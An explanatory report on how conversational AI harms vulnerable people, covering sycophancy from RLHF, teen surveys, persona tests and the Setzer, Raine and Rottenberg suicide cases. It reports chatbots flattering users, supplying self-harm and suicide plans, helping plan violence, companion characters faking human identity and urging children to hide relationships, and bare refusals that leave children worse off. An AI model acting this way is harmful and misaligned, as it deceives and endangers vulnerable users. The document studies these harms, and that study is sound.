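# Harms to vulnerable groups from conversational AI: who is affected, how, and how researchers know

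## Who counts as vulnerable, what counts as harm, and how it is measured

A chatbot, or conversational AI, is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and write each reply by predicting likely next words. OpenAI made chatbots popular when it released ChatGPT in 2022. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for the Virginia legislature, cites Pew Research Center surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of teenagers used chatbots, and roughly a quarter of each group used them almost daily.

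Serious harms linked to chatbots include users dying by suicide after long conversations with one, losing touch with reality, or coming to depend on one for comfort. People have also used chatbots to abuse others who never used one themselves. Accounts of these harms often involve children, women, minorities, older people and people with mental illness. It is harder to establish how often such harm happens and how far the chatbot caused it, and the answers depend heavily on the kind of evidence.

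### Companion apps, general-purpose chatbots and sycophancy

Companies sell general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, for any task a user brings. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character to talk to. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) describes how these apps personalise their replies and simulate intimacy. Both products run on the same kind of software, and their uses overlap. JCOTS cites a six-month study in which people who came with a practical task slid into intimate conversation, a pattern called "relational drift".

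JCOTS concludes that the distinction between general-purpose chatbots and companion apps is not meaningful for policy. That goes a little far, because the same report cites a test in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time and companion apps did so 22.2% of the time. Design and tuning seem to matter even when the products share the same technology.

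Both kinds of chatbot are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of merit. Because agreement is often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or at least qualified. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research by Cheng and colleagues, in which 11 models protected the user's self-image more than humans did, by 45 percentage points on average. The models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

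Part of the explanation lies in training. Companies show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward model, a second program that turns those preferences into a score. They then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. Take a message that reveals a false belief, and let p be the chance that the model agrees with it before this training. For a weak training pressure β,

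change in the chance of agreeing ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

If the raters' preferences have tilted the reward even slightly towards agreement, training pushes the chatbot towards agreement too. The push is proportional to p(1 − p), so it is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or not. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.02, so the same tilt has roughly thirteen times the effect when p is 0.5. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of excessive flattery.

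Human raters weakly prefer answers that agree with the user. In comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowdworkers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a newer dataset with raters from five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference came from cases where the user's claim had merit, but on the public voting site Chatbot Arena, more validating answers won by 23.4 percentage points when the user's moral claim was invalid.

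When the same researchers placed a user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Chatbots with long-term memory of each user work with this kind of context all the time. But the test used invented users and single replies, so how the effect builds up over months of conversation is still unknown.

### Vulnerability as degree and situation

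A vulnerable user is someone more likely than others to be harmed by the same chatbot behaviour, because of age, illness, isolation or social position. Vulnerability is a matter of degree and can change within a week. Chavan and colleagues single out children, older people and people with mental health problems, but add that these groups may benefit greatly from emotionally responsive AI. Such lists are a sensible place to start, though they leave out some vulnerable people.

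Vulnerability can be temporary. For example, a healthy man of fifty whose wife has just died might be sleeping badly and talking to a chatbot at three in the morning because his friends have stopped calling. A year ago, a flattering chatbot would have bored him. Now, if he writes that he is a nuisance to his children and should leave them alone, a chatbot that agrees may cut him off from the people best placed to help. In another year, he may be at no more risk than his neighbours.

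A fifteen-year-old with no diagnosis may also be vulnerable. She has less experience than an adult in recognizing flattery or courtship, and she relies on parents and teachers who may know nothing about her conversations with a chatbot. This matters little when the chatbot is helping her with algebra, but it may matter a lot after she falls out with her friends. JCOTS considers minors possibly more susceptible because of their developmental needs, but it also finds documented harm among adults and limited scientific evidence on minors specifically.

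A study that recruited people by psychiatric diagnosis would exclude both of them, and a safeguard only for users under 18 would not protect the widower.

### Three routes to harm

Harm means that someone ends up worse off: dead, injured, distressed, deluded, isolated, humiliated, poorer or badly served. A bad reply is not in itself a harm, since a user may laugh it off when a chatbot endorses a strange belief. Many studies still measure replies, because replies are easy to collect and grave injuries are rare. Showing that those replies harm users takes further evidence.

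Sometimes a chatbot harms the person using it, for instance by encouraging self-harm or becoming a substitute for friends. Most of the emotional and relational harms that JCOTS lists are of this kind. They include delusional spirals, in which the user and chatbot build up a false belief together, and emotional dependence, in which the user needs the chatbot for comfort and suffers when it changes or disappears. Sometimes a person uses a chatbot to harm someone else, for example by generating a sexualised image of a woman he knows. The third kind of harm is unequal service, in which a chatbot gives worse answers or harsher judgements to people of a particular race or sex, or with a particular dialect or disability.

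These harms need different remedies. Age checks and crisis messages may protect users, but they don't help the woman in the image, whose vulnerability has little to do with her state of mind. Unequal service can go unnoticed even by the people it harms, because someone who gets poor advice seldom sees the better advice another person got and so has no reason to complain.

### The kinds of evidence

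In surveys, people report what they do and how they feel. Researchers can use the answers to estimate how common a practice is, and among whom. But the answers depend on memory and candour, exclude people who decline to respond, and usually describe each respondent at only one point in time.

Lawsuit records can show in detail what a chatbot told one person and, if internal documents are released, what the company knew. But the parties choose what to file, and a complaint consists of allegations that no court has yet tested. A few severe cases also can't show how common such harm is, and neither can press investigations. According to JCOTS, the New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within a year, but nobody knows how many users in a similar state were unharmed.

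Researchers can use chat logs, the saved conversations of real users, to see how an exchange develops and which replies came before which messages. These logs usually have a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way people enter a study is related to the result. One study in the JCOTS report draws on more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who all said they had suffered severe psychological harm, so researchers cannot tell from these logs what happens to a typical user.

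In a persona test, researchers pose as a vulnerable user, such as a depressed teenager, and record the chatbot's answers. The test shows whether a chatbot will give a dangerous reply to a particular message, but not how often real teenagers write such messages or what they do after reading the reply.

To run thousands of conversations, researchers replace the human tester with a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a person with a given condition and aim. They often also use a model judge, a language model that scores or labels the conversations. This lets them compare many chatbots under the same conditions, but a simulated patient may not write like a real one, and the judge may err. Results from Bhattacharjee and colleagues give some idea of the size of these problems, although their simulated users sent only one prewritten message each. Their judge matched the majority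 of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. The messages were less reliable, as each was meant to use a particular tactic, such as flattery or emotional pressure, but two independent model judges both detected the intended tactic in only about three-quarters of a sample.

In a matched-message test, testers send a chatbot the same request but change the sender's apparent identity, for example by using a different name or dialect, to see whether it treats groups differently. Replies vary by chance, so testers must repeat each comparison many times. The method is also limited because a name in a message conveys much less about a person than a long conversation does.

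Randomised trials assign people by chance to different chatbots or to none. Of these methods, they show most directly whether a chatbot's behaviour changed its users. In a trial with 3,000 participants that JCOTS describes, uncritical affirmation from a chatbot made later interactions with people feel like more effort. But trials are least able to study the most serious harms, because they tend to last only days or weeks and no ethical researcher would expose people to a serious risk of suicide or psychosis.

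Findings of every kind also become outdated quickly because companies keep changing their products. JCOTS warns that a chatbot in 2022 can perform quite differently from the same chatbot in 2024.

### How many people turn to chatbots for support

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, in a study by the research institute RAND and its partners. Their JAMA Pediatrics paper, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, estimates that 19.2%, or about 8.2 million people, had sought mental health advice from a chatbot. A comparable survey by the same team found 13.1% in 2024, according to AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026). Random sampling error on the newer figure would be about 2.4 percentage points either way, before any allowance for weighting,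 so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise if the earlier survey was of similar size.

Among those who had sought such advice, McBain and colleagues found that 42.8% did so at least monthly and 63.3% had told nobody. The odds of having sought advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. They were also about twice as high for young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician as for those who had not. The second difference suggests that young people often use chatbots alongside professional care. Of those who had sought advice, 91.7% called it somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers noted that a sycophantic answer can also feel helpful. AJMC reports that only 58.4% of the people invited completed the survey, which did not ask which chatbots respondents had used or what kind of conversations they had had.

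Adults also use AI for companionship and emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults before a trial of human relationships with AI. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of the people who had used AI in these ways, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots and 5% had used AI designed for companionship. The sample matched the census, but people willing to talk to an AI every weekday for a month may have been unusually comfortable with it. JCOTS quotes a lower figure from Pew for American adults, 14% of whom use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

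The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published the widest survey in November 2026. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. In 14 of the countries, the researchers used non-random online samples (*New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate*, 2026), so the percentages describe the respondents better than they describe young people in those countries generally. Across the countries, a median of 93% of respondents had a close friend in person, which suggests that the typical AI companion user is not friendless.

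Even so, respondents who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The chatbots may have made them lonely, but lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a chatbot, or a third factor may cause both. In the same survey, safety at home, household finances and the relationship with a caregiver were all strongly linked to how young people rated their lives, and any of these could be that third factor. For example, a teenager who feels unsafe at home may well be lonelier than her classmates and more inclined to talk to a chatbot.

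Even if a chatbot relieves loneliness, its users may still be lonelier than other people. Suppose people who take up an AI friend start at 60 on a 100-point loneliness scale, while everyone else scores 40. If the chatbot lowers its users' scores to 55, they will still score 15 points higher than everyone else in a later survey. Gallup's researchers acknowledge this limitation, saying in a passage quoted by Gault that their findings "cannot determine whether young people turn to AI because they feel lonely". Surveying the same people before and after they start using a chatbot would rule out some explanations, and random assignment can rule out more. Kirk and colleagues used random assignment and found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health after four weeks.

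## What teenagers report, and what testers posing as teenagers found

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, criminologists who run the Cyberbullying Research Center, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 anonymously online about their experiences with chatbots and published the results in the Journal of Adolescence in 2026. According to *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots*, a press release from Hinduja's university, Florida Atlantic, 60.2% had used a chatbot at least once or twice. Among those users, 85% gave entertainment as a reason, 65.6% advice, 60.1% friendship and 49.2% emotional or mental health support. More than a third used chatbots for romantic companionship.

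The 60.2% is close to Pew's figure of 64%, but the two surveys differ on daily use. Hinduja and Patchin found that 11.4% used a chatbot every day or nearly every day. In Pew's survey of 1,458 teenagers of the same ages, more than a quarter did so daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*. Hinduja and Patchin asked about "conversational AI" chatbots, a term Gallagher (2026) uses as another name for AI companions in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*. If some teenagers understood it that way and didn't count using ChatGPT for homework, that would explain both the low daily use and the high share looking for friendship. The harm rates would then describe companion-style conversations better than chatbot use in general.

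### Nearly half of whom?

The survey covered 13 kinds of harmful experience. Most of the rates below come from the paper's abstract, as reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*. The figures for dishonesty and bias come from Gallagher. The last column shows each rate multiplied by 60.2%, which assumes that the published rates are shares of chatbot users.

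| Experience | Share of users | Implied share of all teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Request for personal information that made them uncomfortable | 32.3% | 19.4% |
| Feeling manipulated or pressured | 23.1% | 13.9% |
| Encouragement to act unethically or illegally | 18.7% | 11.3% |
| False information | 17.1% | 10.3% |
| Prompting towards risky behaviour | 15.2% | 9.2% |
| Messages about self-harm | 14.7% | 8.8% |
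| Messages about suicide | 13.0% | 7.8% |
| Dishonesty | 12.1% | 7.3% |
| Bias | 9% | 5.4% |
| At least one of the 13 | 47.1% | 28.4% |

The university's release describes the 47.1% figure for harmful experiences as a share of users in one place and of all the teenagers surveyed in another, and the abstract gives no base. It is much more likely to be a share of users, because teenagers who have never used a chatbot have no such experience to report, and Gallagher explicitly calls it a share of users. If it were a share of all teenagers surveyed, 78% of users would have had a harmful experience. The better estimate is that about 28% of American teenagers have had one. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites the self-harm and suicide rates as shares of all adolescents, which probably overstates both by about two-thirds.

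The wording of the items is a bigger problem. In the abstract, 13.0% of respondents were exposed to suicidal messages, while in the release, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts. A teenager who types something bleak and gets a helpline number has received a message about suicide but hasn't been encouraged to consider it. Similarly, 17.1% received false information according to the abstract, but the release specifies false information about the teenagers themselves. The release's wording seems more plausible, because almost anyone who uses a chatbot for homework will eventually get a wrong answer, and 17.1% would be too low for false information of any kind.

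### Why boys and heterosexual teenagers reported more

Thirteen-year-olds, boys, heterosexual teenagers and white teenagers reported most of these experiences at higher rates than their peers. The researchers call the result for sexual orientation counterintuitive because earlier work found that LGBTQ+ teenagers face more risk online.

Heavier use may explain part of the gap between boys and girls. If every conversation carried a 1% chance of an unpleasant moment, someone who had 20 conversations would have an 18% chance of at least one, and someone who had 100 would have a 63% chance. American boys use chatbots more often than girls, according to the Digital Wellness Lab's *Recommendations for Industry*. Boys in Hinduja and Patchin's survey were also more likely than girls to use chatbots for friendship, support and romance.

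But heavier use does little to explain the other gaps. Hinduja and Patchin found no meaningful difference in use by age or sexual orientation. White, black and multiracial teenagers reported more use than Hispanic teenagers, so use alone can't easily explain why white teenagers reported more harm than black teenagers. Pew even found that black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely than white teenagers to use chatbots, according to Gizmodo's *64% of Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots*.

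The gaps in reported harm by sex and by sexual orientation may reflect the same underlying difference. The researchers used chi-squared tests, which check whether two traits occur together more often than expected by chance. Testing sex and sexual orientation separately can't show which of them matters. In American surveys, more girls than boys identify as bisexual or otherwise not heterosexual, so if boys report more harm for any reason, heterosexual teenagers as a group will tend to report more too.

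The way teenagers answer surveys could also contribute. A 13-year-old who is new to chatbots may be alarmed by a message that wouldn't bother a 17-year-old. A gay teenager who has faced years of hostility online may not think a pushy chatbot is worth mentioning. Some respondents also tick boxes carelessly or as a joke, which inflates the rarest answers most. For instance, more users reported messages about suicide than reported bias or dishonesty, which is odd. Boys in this survey were also more likely than girls to claim each personal reason for using a chatbot, including emotional support, whereas McBain and colleagues found that girls and young women were more likely to seek mental health advice from one.

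The bias figure limits how much users who carelessly ticked every box could have inflated the results. Only 9% of users reported bias, so at most 9% can have ticked every box. Even in the extreme case where all of them did so carelessly, removing them would cut the rate for messages about suicide from 13.0% to about 4.4% of the remaining users, or about one in 23.

### Three invented 13-year-olds

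Teenagers can only report harms they notice, and they may not see a cheerful answer as harmful even if it contains dangerous advice. In a persona test, researchers pose as teenagers and read the answers themselves. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, registered ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds. "Bridget" asked about suicide and self-harm, "Sophie" about eating disorders and "Brad" about drugs and alcohol. The researchers used 20 prepared prompts for each character and recorded conversations of up to two hours. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, but the company neither verified ages nor recorded consent.

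The researchers then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API, the connection that programmers use to reach the model. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of the 1,200 answers were harmful, and that 47% of the harmful answers contained suggestions for continuing the conversation. Altiorem's summary of the report, *Fake friend*, gives a harmful-answer rate of 66% for eating disorders, and the 2026 review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* gives 44% for Bridget. Each character accounts for 400 answers, and 638 answers were harmful in total, so these figures imply a rate of about 50% for Brad.

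The test's 1,200 answers make it look a little larger than it is, because they all respond to 60 questions that a campaign group chose. Repeating each prompt 20 times shows how much the answers vary by chance. Milder questions would have produced fewer harmful answers. The label "harmful" also covers answers that vary widely in seriousness. In Bridget's case, it included both advice on making self-harm less dangerous and a complete suicide plan.

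Journalists at the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* reports that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky behaviour but then supplied a detailed, personalised plan for it. These conversations are important evidence because API answers can differ from those in the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI adds its own instructions and safeguards. OpenAI responded that it was still refining the chatbot. Gizmodo reports that the company later came under pressure to add parental controls and automatic settings for minors, following a lawsuit over a death.

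### Eating disorders

Sophie's questions may have produced the worst results because they look ordinary. Chatbots can reasonably help the many adults who ask how to lose weight, but the same help can be dangerous for a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. Suicide risk is easier to detect because fewer harmless messages mention suicide.

In a second persona study with similar findings, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2026) posed as adolescents and asked chatbots about eating, weight and appearance. Nagata and colleagues report that the answers often drew on social ideals of appearance instead of clinical advice, even when the question suggested disordered thinking or harmful behaviour. Because the study was qualitative, it is more useful for seeing how answers go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

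Researchers have less evidence about what happens to teenagers who get such answers. Nagata and colleagues cite a survey of 600 Pakistani students in which those who saw more AI-generated content had lower self-esteem and less satisfaction with their bodies. A study of young people in Mexico found a similar link with AI use, though the link was weaker where parents were involved. Neither study can show that AI caused the dissatisfaction, because a teenager who dislikes her body may seek out this content. Both studies may also have more to do with AI images than with conversation.

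According to the same review, content about looks and masculinity may worsen disordered eating and muscle dysmorphia (a preoccupation with being too small) in adolescent boys. AI-generated images tend to reinforce the stereotype that eating disorders affect only young white women. CCDH's one character with an eating disorder was a girl, so its test doesn't show how ChatGPT would have answered a boy who wanted to get leaner and more muscular.

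### Companion apps and newer models

Testers have found some of the most troubling behaviour on companion apps. ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, opened accounts on Character.AI for invented children and logged 173 instances of what it called emotional manipulation and addiction. Some characters insisted that they were human and made up evidence for it. Others said they felt abandoned while the child was away, and several told children to hide romantic relationships from their parents. Because 173 is a count, it doesn't show how much of an ordinary conversation consists of such behaviour.

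In a study by Clark (2025), which Nagata and colleagues also review, 90% of the companion and emotional-support chatbots backed an invented depressed teenager's plan to withdraw from other people and talk only to AI companions. Nagata and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment of companion apps by Common Sense Media, a group that advises families on technology, as evidence that chatbots can produce age-inappropriate material on sex, self-harm, violence, drugs and racial stereotypes.

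Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) compared companion apps with general-purpose chatbots in *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*. They selected the most visited services of each type, excluding pornographic ones and those designed for mental health, and tested them with simulated adolescent health crises. JCOTS bases the wide gap it reports between the two types on a test of this kind.

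Common Sense Media wrote scenarios to test how general-purpose chatbots respond when adolescents talk about suicide through vague hints, casual language and details that emerge gradually. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most chatbots responded with crisis resources, and that newer versions did significantly better than older ones when the fictional teenager stated a suicidal wish directly.

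Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers spent four months testing ChatGPT-5, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta AI, using versions for teenagers where they could. In November 2025 they advised teenagers not to use chatbots for mental health advice or emotional support, according to *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025). The companies have since released newer models.

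CCDH returned in March 2026 with a test it ran with CNN. It posed as two 13-year-old boys, one in Virginia and one in Dublin, and sent hundreds of prompts about violent attacks to ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Character.AI and Replika. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their answers, according to *ChatGPT, Meta AI, and Gemini help plan violence, report says* (2026). Because these prompts were about violence, the result doesn't show whether Bridget, Sophie or Brad would have fared any better than in 2025.

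### What young people actually type

Few teenagers work through 20 prepared questions about self-harm, so researchers would need to know how often real teenagers have risky conversations to estimate how often they receive dangerous answers. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, looked at what 3,363 young Americans typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. The data came from Aura, which sells parents an app for monitoring their children's devices. The app's optional keyboard records what the child types.

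The researchers analysed 42,355 app-days, each containing everything one user typed into one app on one day. A language model labelled each app-day with one or more of 11 themes. The researchers checked its labels against 360 records that people had labelled, and the model scored 0.807 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for broad patterns, but small differences between themes may be due to labelling errors.

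Young people used AI as a tool, such as for homework or information, on 62% of app-days. Violence and sexual role-play each appeared on 15%, and romantic role-play on 8%, with some overlap. Requests for help with sadness, anxiety or loneliness appeared on only 3% of app-days, but 12.4% of users made at least one. The 16% of users who engaged in sexual role-play did so on about 12 app-days each, compared with about three for those who sought emotional support.

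The violence figure needs careful interpretation because the category included punches and slaps in made-up stories, as might appear in a child's fight scene about a cartoon hero. But the researchers saw a great deal of explicit and violent sexual role-play while labelling, and app-days with violence had higher word counts than those with any other theme.

Younger children had more of these conversations. Violence appeared on 15–24% of app-days among users under 12 and on 6–8% among those aged 16 and 17. Sexual role-play appeared on 11–19% of app-days in the younger group, while neither sexual nor romantic role-play exceeded 8% in the older group. This makes it more likely that 13-year-olds run into more trouble than older teenagers, as teenagers' reports to Hinduja and Patchin suggested. Some of the ages are wrong, however. Parents had listed eight users as one-year-olds, and an older sibling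 may sometimes have been using the device.

Most of the role-play took place on apps sold for companionship, but ChatGPT was popular enough to appear under every theme. Of the 417 users who sought help with sadness or anxiety, more than 250 used ChatGPT. It therefore makes sense to test a general-purpose chatbot with a character like Bridget, even though most teenagers mainly use it as a tool.

The worst answers might occur on roughly one in 750 app-days. This estimate assumes that one in ten of the app-days with sadness or anxiety included a message as serious as Bridget's, and that 44% of those messages got a harmful answer, which gives about 57 of the 42,355 app-days. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Even one in 750 would affect many teenagers in a country where most of them use chatbots.

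Maheux and colleagues could see only the children's side of each conversation, so they couldn't tell how the chatbots responded or who first brought up sex or violence. They also had no category for eating disorders or drugs. They argue their figures are probably too low, because these children had parents who paid for monitoring, and children with something to hide could switch the keyboard off. But parents may buy monitoring because they are already worried about a child, which would push the figures up. Several of the researchers work for Aura, which benefits when parents are worried about their children.

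### When a refusal does harm

Making the chatbot refuse is a simple way to stop Bridget from getting a dangerous answer. In *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) asked 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people whether refusing would keep a child safe. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, studied documented cases of abuse, neglect and online harm. They then had an AI research agent generate 100 scenarios of children in trouble and chose 12 of the resulting messages. For each message, they collected real chatbot answers and picked two that differed in length, in whether the chatbot refused, or in whether it suggested human help. Each practitioner judged two or three of these pairs.

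Several practitioners thought a bare refusal could leave a child worse off. One described a student who has always heard that there is nobody to lean on, finally asks for help and gets none. The student may conclude that "you can never reach out for any type of support". Another called it irresponsible to leave a child with no follow-up and no way to get through the next few moments. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, similarly argue that refusals and crisis referrals may protect developers while failing to meet adolescents' immediate needs. They are equally wary of open-ended therapy from an untested chatbot, and want chatbots to guide young people to evidence-based support.

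The practitioners also found harm in answers with no forbidden content, which would pass a safety test that searches for dangerous instructions. In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner, and a chatbot simply suggested gifts. In another, a child didn't have enough food, and a chatbot told the child to talk to a parent. One practitioner pointed out that the parent's addiction might be the reason for the lack of food, and that the conversation could then go very badly.

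Even a correct referral can fail. One practitioner said that a girl who believes she is in a loving relationship won't call a sexual assault hotline, because the name implies violence and she doesn't see her relationship as violent. The same practitioner worried that telling children that school staff must by law report abuse would frighten them out of asking for help. Practitioners preferred answers that acknowledged the child's feelings, named the danger plainly, and pointed to a specific person or service.

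These are professional predictions, and nobody followed real children to see how a refusal affected them. The researchers also chose the answers for contrast, so the study doesn't show how often chatbots refuse. The study is also no excuse for the answers Bridget received, because practitioners were alarmed by replies that gave dangerous information. They wanted replies that withheld the information and kept the child talking.

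The practitioners disagreed about how much a chatbot should ask. Most wanted it to learn more about the child's situation before giving advice, and some wanted it to recommend a nearby clinic or support group. But one was bothered that a chatbot asked where the child lived, a concern similar to the most common complaint in Hinduja and Patchin's survey. Another suggested that instead of asking the child's age, the chatbot could list the help available at each age and let the child find the right line.

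## Suicides and the lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT

CCDH made Bridget up, so her case can't show what a real user would do after reading ChatGPT's answers. When a real user dies by suicide, the family may find the saved messages. Three such cases are unusually well documented: Sewell Setzer, 14, who used Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, and Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who used ChatGPT. In all three, the chatbot at some point objected to suicide or recommended help, and the conversations continued afterward.

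### Sewell Setzer

Setzer lived in Florida and died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleged that he began using Character.AI shortly after turning 14 in April 2023 and that his mental health soon declined severely. The character he grew attached to came from Game of Thrones. In screenshots described by the ABA Journal, it told him it loved him and urged him to come home to it as soon as possible.

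Garcia read that last message as an invitation to die. A language model continuing a love story could easily produce the same line without any sign that it had detected what Setzer meant. The reply was still unsafe, because Setzer had already mentioned suicide to the chatbot, and a person who knew that would have stopped the role-play.

The chatbot had responded better on another occasion. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in October 2024 that when Setzer mentioned suicidal thoughts, the character objected and told him it wouldn't let him hurt himself. The app also displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up. But the character spoke as a girlfriend who could not bear to lose him, which may have strengthened his attachment, and it didn't direct him to anyone who could help.

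Setzer's age, his death and the existence of these exchanges are documented. Garcia's claims that the company designed the app to manipulate users like her son, and that it caused his decline, remain allegations. The messages also need some care as evidence because Character.AI allowed users to rewrite a character's replies, and the company said that Setzer had written some of the most sexually explicit ones himself.

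### Adam Raine

Raine, a Californian, started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to a summary of his parents' complaint by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. He died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods, encouraged him to keep his plans from his family and offered to help him write a note.

They also allege in the complaint that OpenAI could see the danger because its automated moderation system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm. They say nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a related allegation that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

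OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms by using it without a parent's consent and getting around its safeguards. OpenAI denied causing his death and said that the complaint quoted his messages selectively.

OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that the safeguard worked as designed, while the family can cite them as evidence that the software repeatedly detected a crisis and had no stronger response than the message that had already failed. Neither side disputes that the conversations took place, but they disagree about what the full record shows, whether the design was defective and whether a different response would have saved him.

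In October 2025 the family also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules in the year before Raine's death, replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to keep talking. Several of the practitioners in the study by Cha and colleagues also wanted the conversation to continue, because they thought a bare refusal could leave a child worse off. But they wanted the chatbot to withhold dangerous information and direct the child to a specific person, which is very different from what the Raines describe.

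### Sophie Rottenberg

Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst in Washington, left her job in 2024, travelled and climbed Kilimanjaro. That autumn she told her parents about poor sleep and anxiety, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word depression. She died in early February 2025. Her best friend later found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation, spanning months, with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

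ChatGPT recommended 988, the American crisis line, but NPR could not establish whether Rottenberg contacted it. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wrote in the New York Times in August 2025 that Harry had also urged her daughter to reach out to someone and had suggested ordinary ways of coping. But Harry also helped Rottenberg revise her last letter to her parents. Rottenberg had a human therapist, who did not know she was suicidal.

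Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from confiding in other people. This is plausible, because telling Harry may have brought enough relief to make it easier not to tell anyone else, and Harry couldn't phone her parents. But she may have told nobody even without the chatbot, as happens in many suicides, and the conversations may have given her some comfort in the meantime. The log of what she wrote to ChatGPT can't show what she would have done without it.

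Her parents decided not to sue, so no opposing lawyer has tested their account. But they also have no damages to win, and they gave NPR the log itself.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human, which a chatbot's suggestion doesn't provide. A chatbot that automatically alerted somebody would close this gap but have drawbacks. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quotes an estimate by Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. On that estimate, at least 96 of every hundred alerts would concern someone who would have survived that period anyway. Many of them would still need help, but some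 people already avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation, and they might stop confiding in the chatbot too.

### The Setzer ruling and the end of Character.AI's independence

Garcia's suit produced the first important ruling. Character.AI's lawyers argued that the US First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred her claims. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains. Futurism quotes her remark that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words strung together by a language model are speech.

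Conway also held that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app, but not for claims based on ideas or expressions within it. This matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. On this reasoning, a family can bring a product liability claim because an app let a 14-year-old into a sexual conversation without a proper age check, but not because a character expressed a bleak view of life. The distinction may be hard to apply to software whose design determines what it writes.

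Conway let the product claims proceed against Character.AI, its founders and Google, but dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She did not rule on why Setzer died. At that stage, as The Dispatch explains, a judge assumes that all the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether the plaintiff could win.

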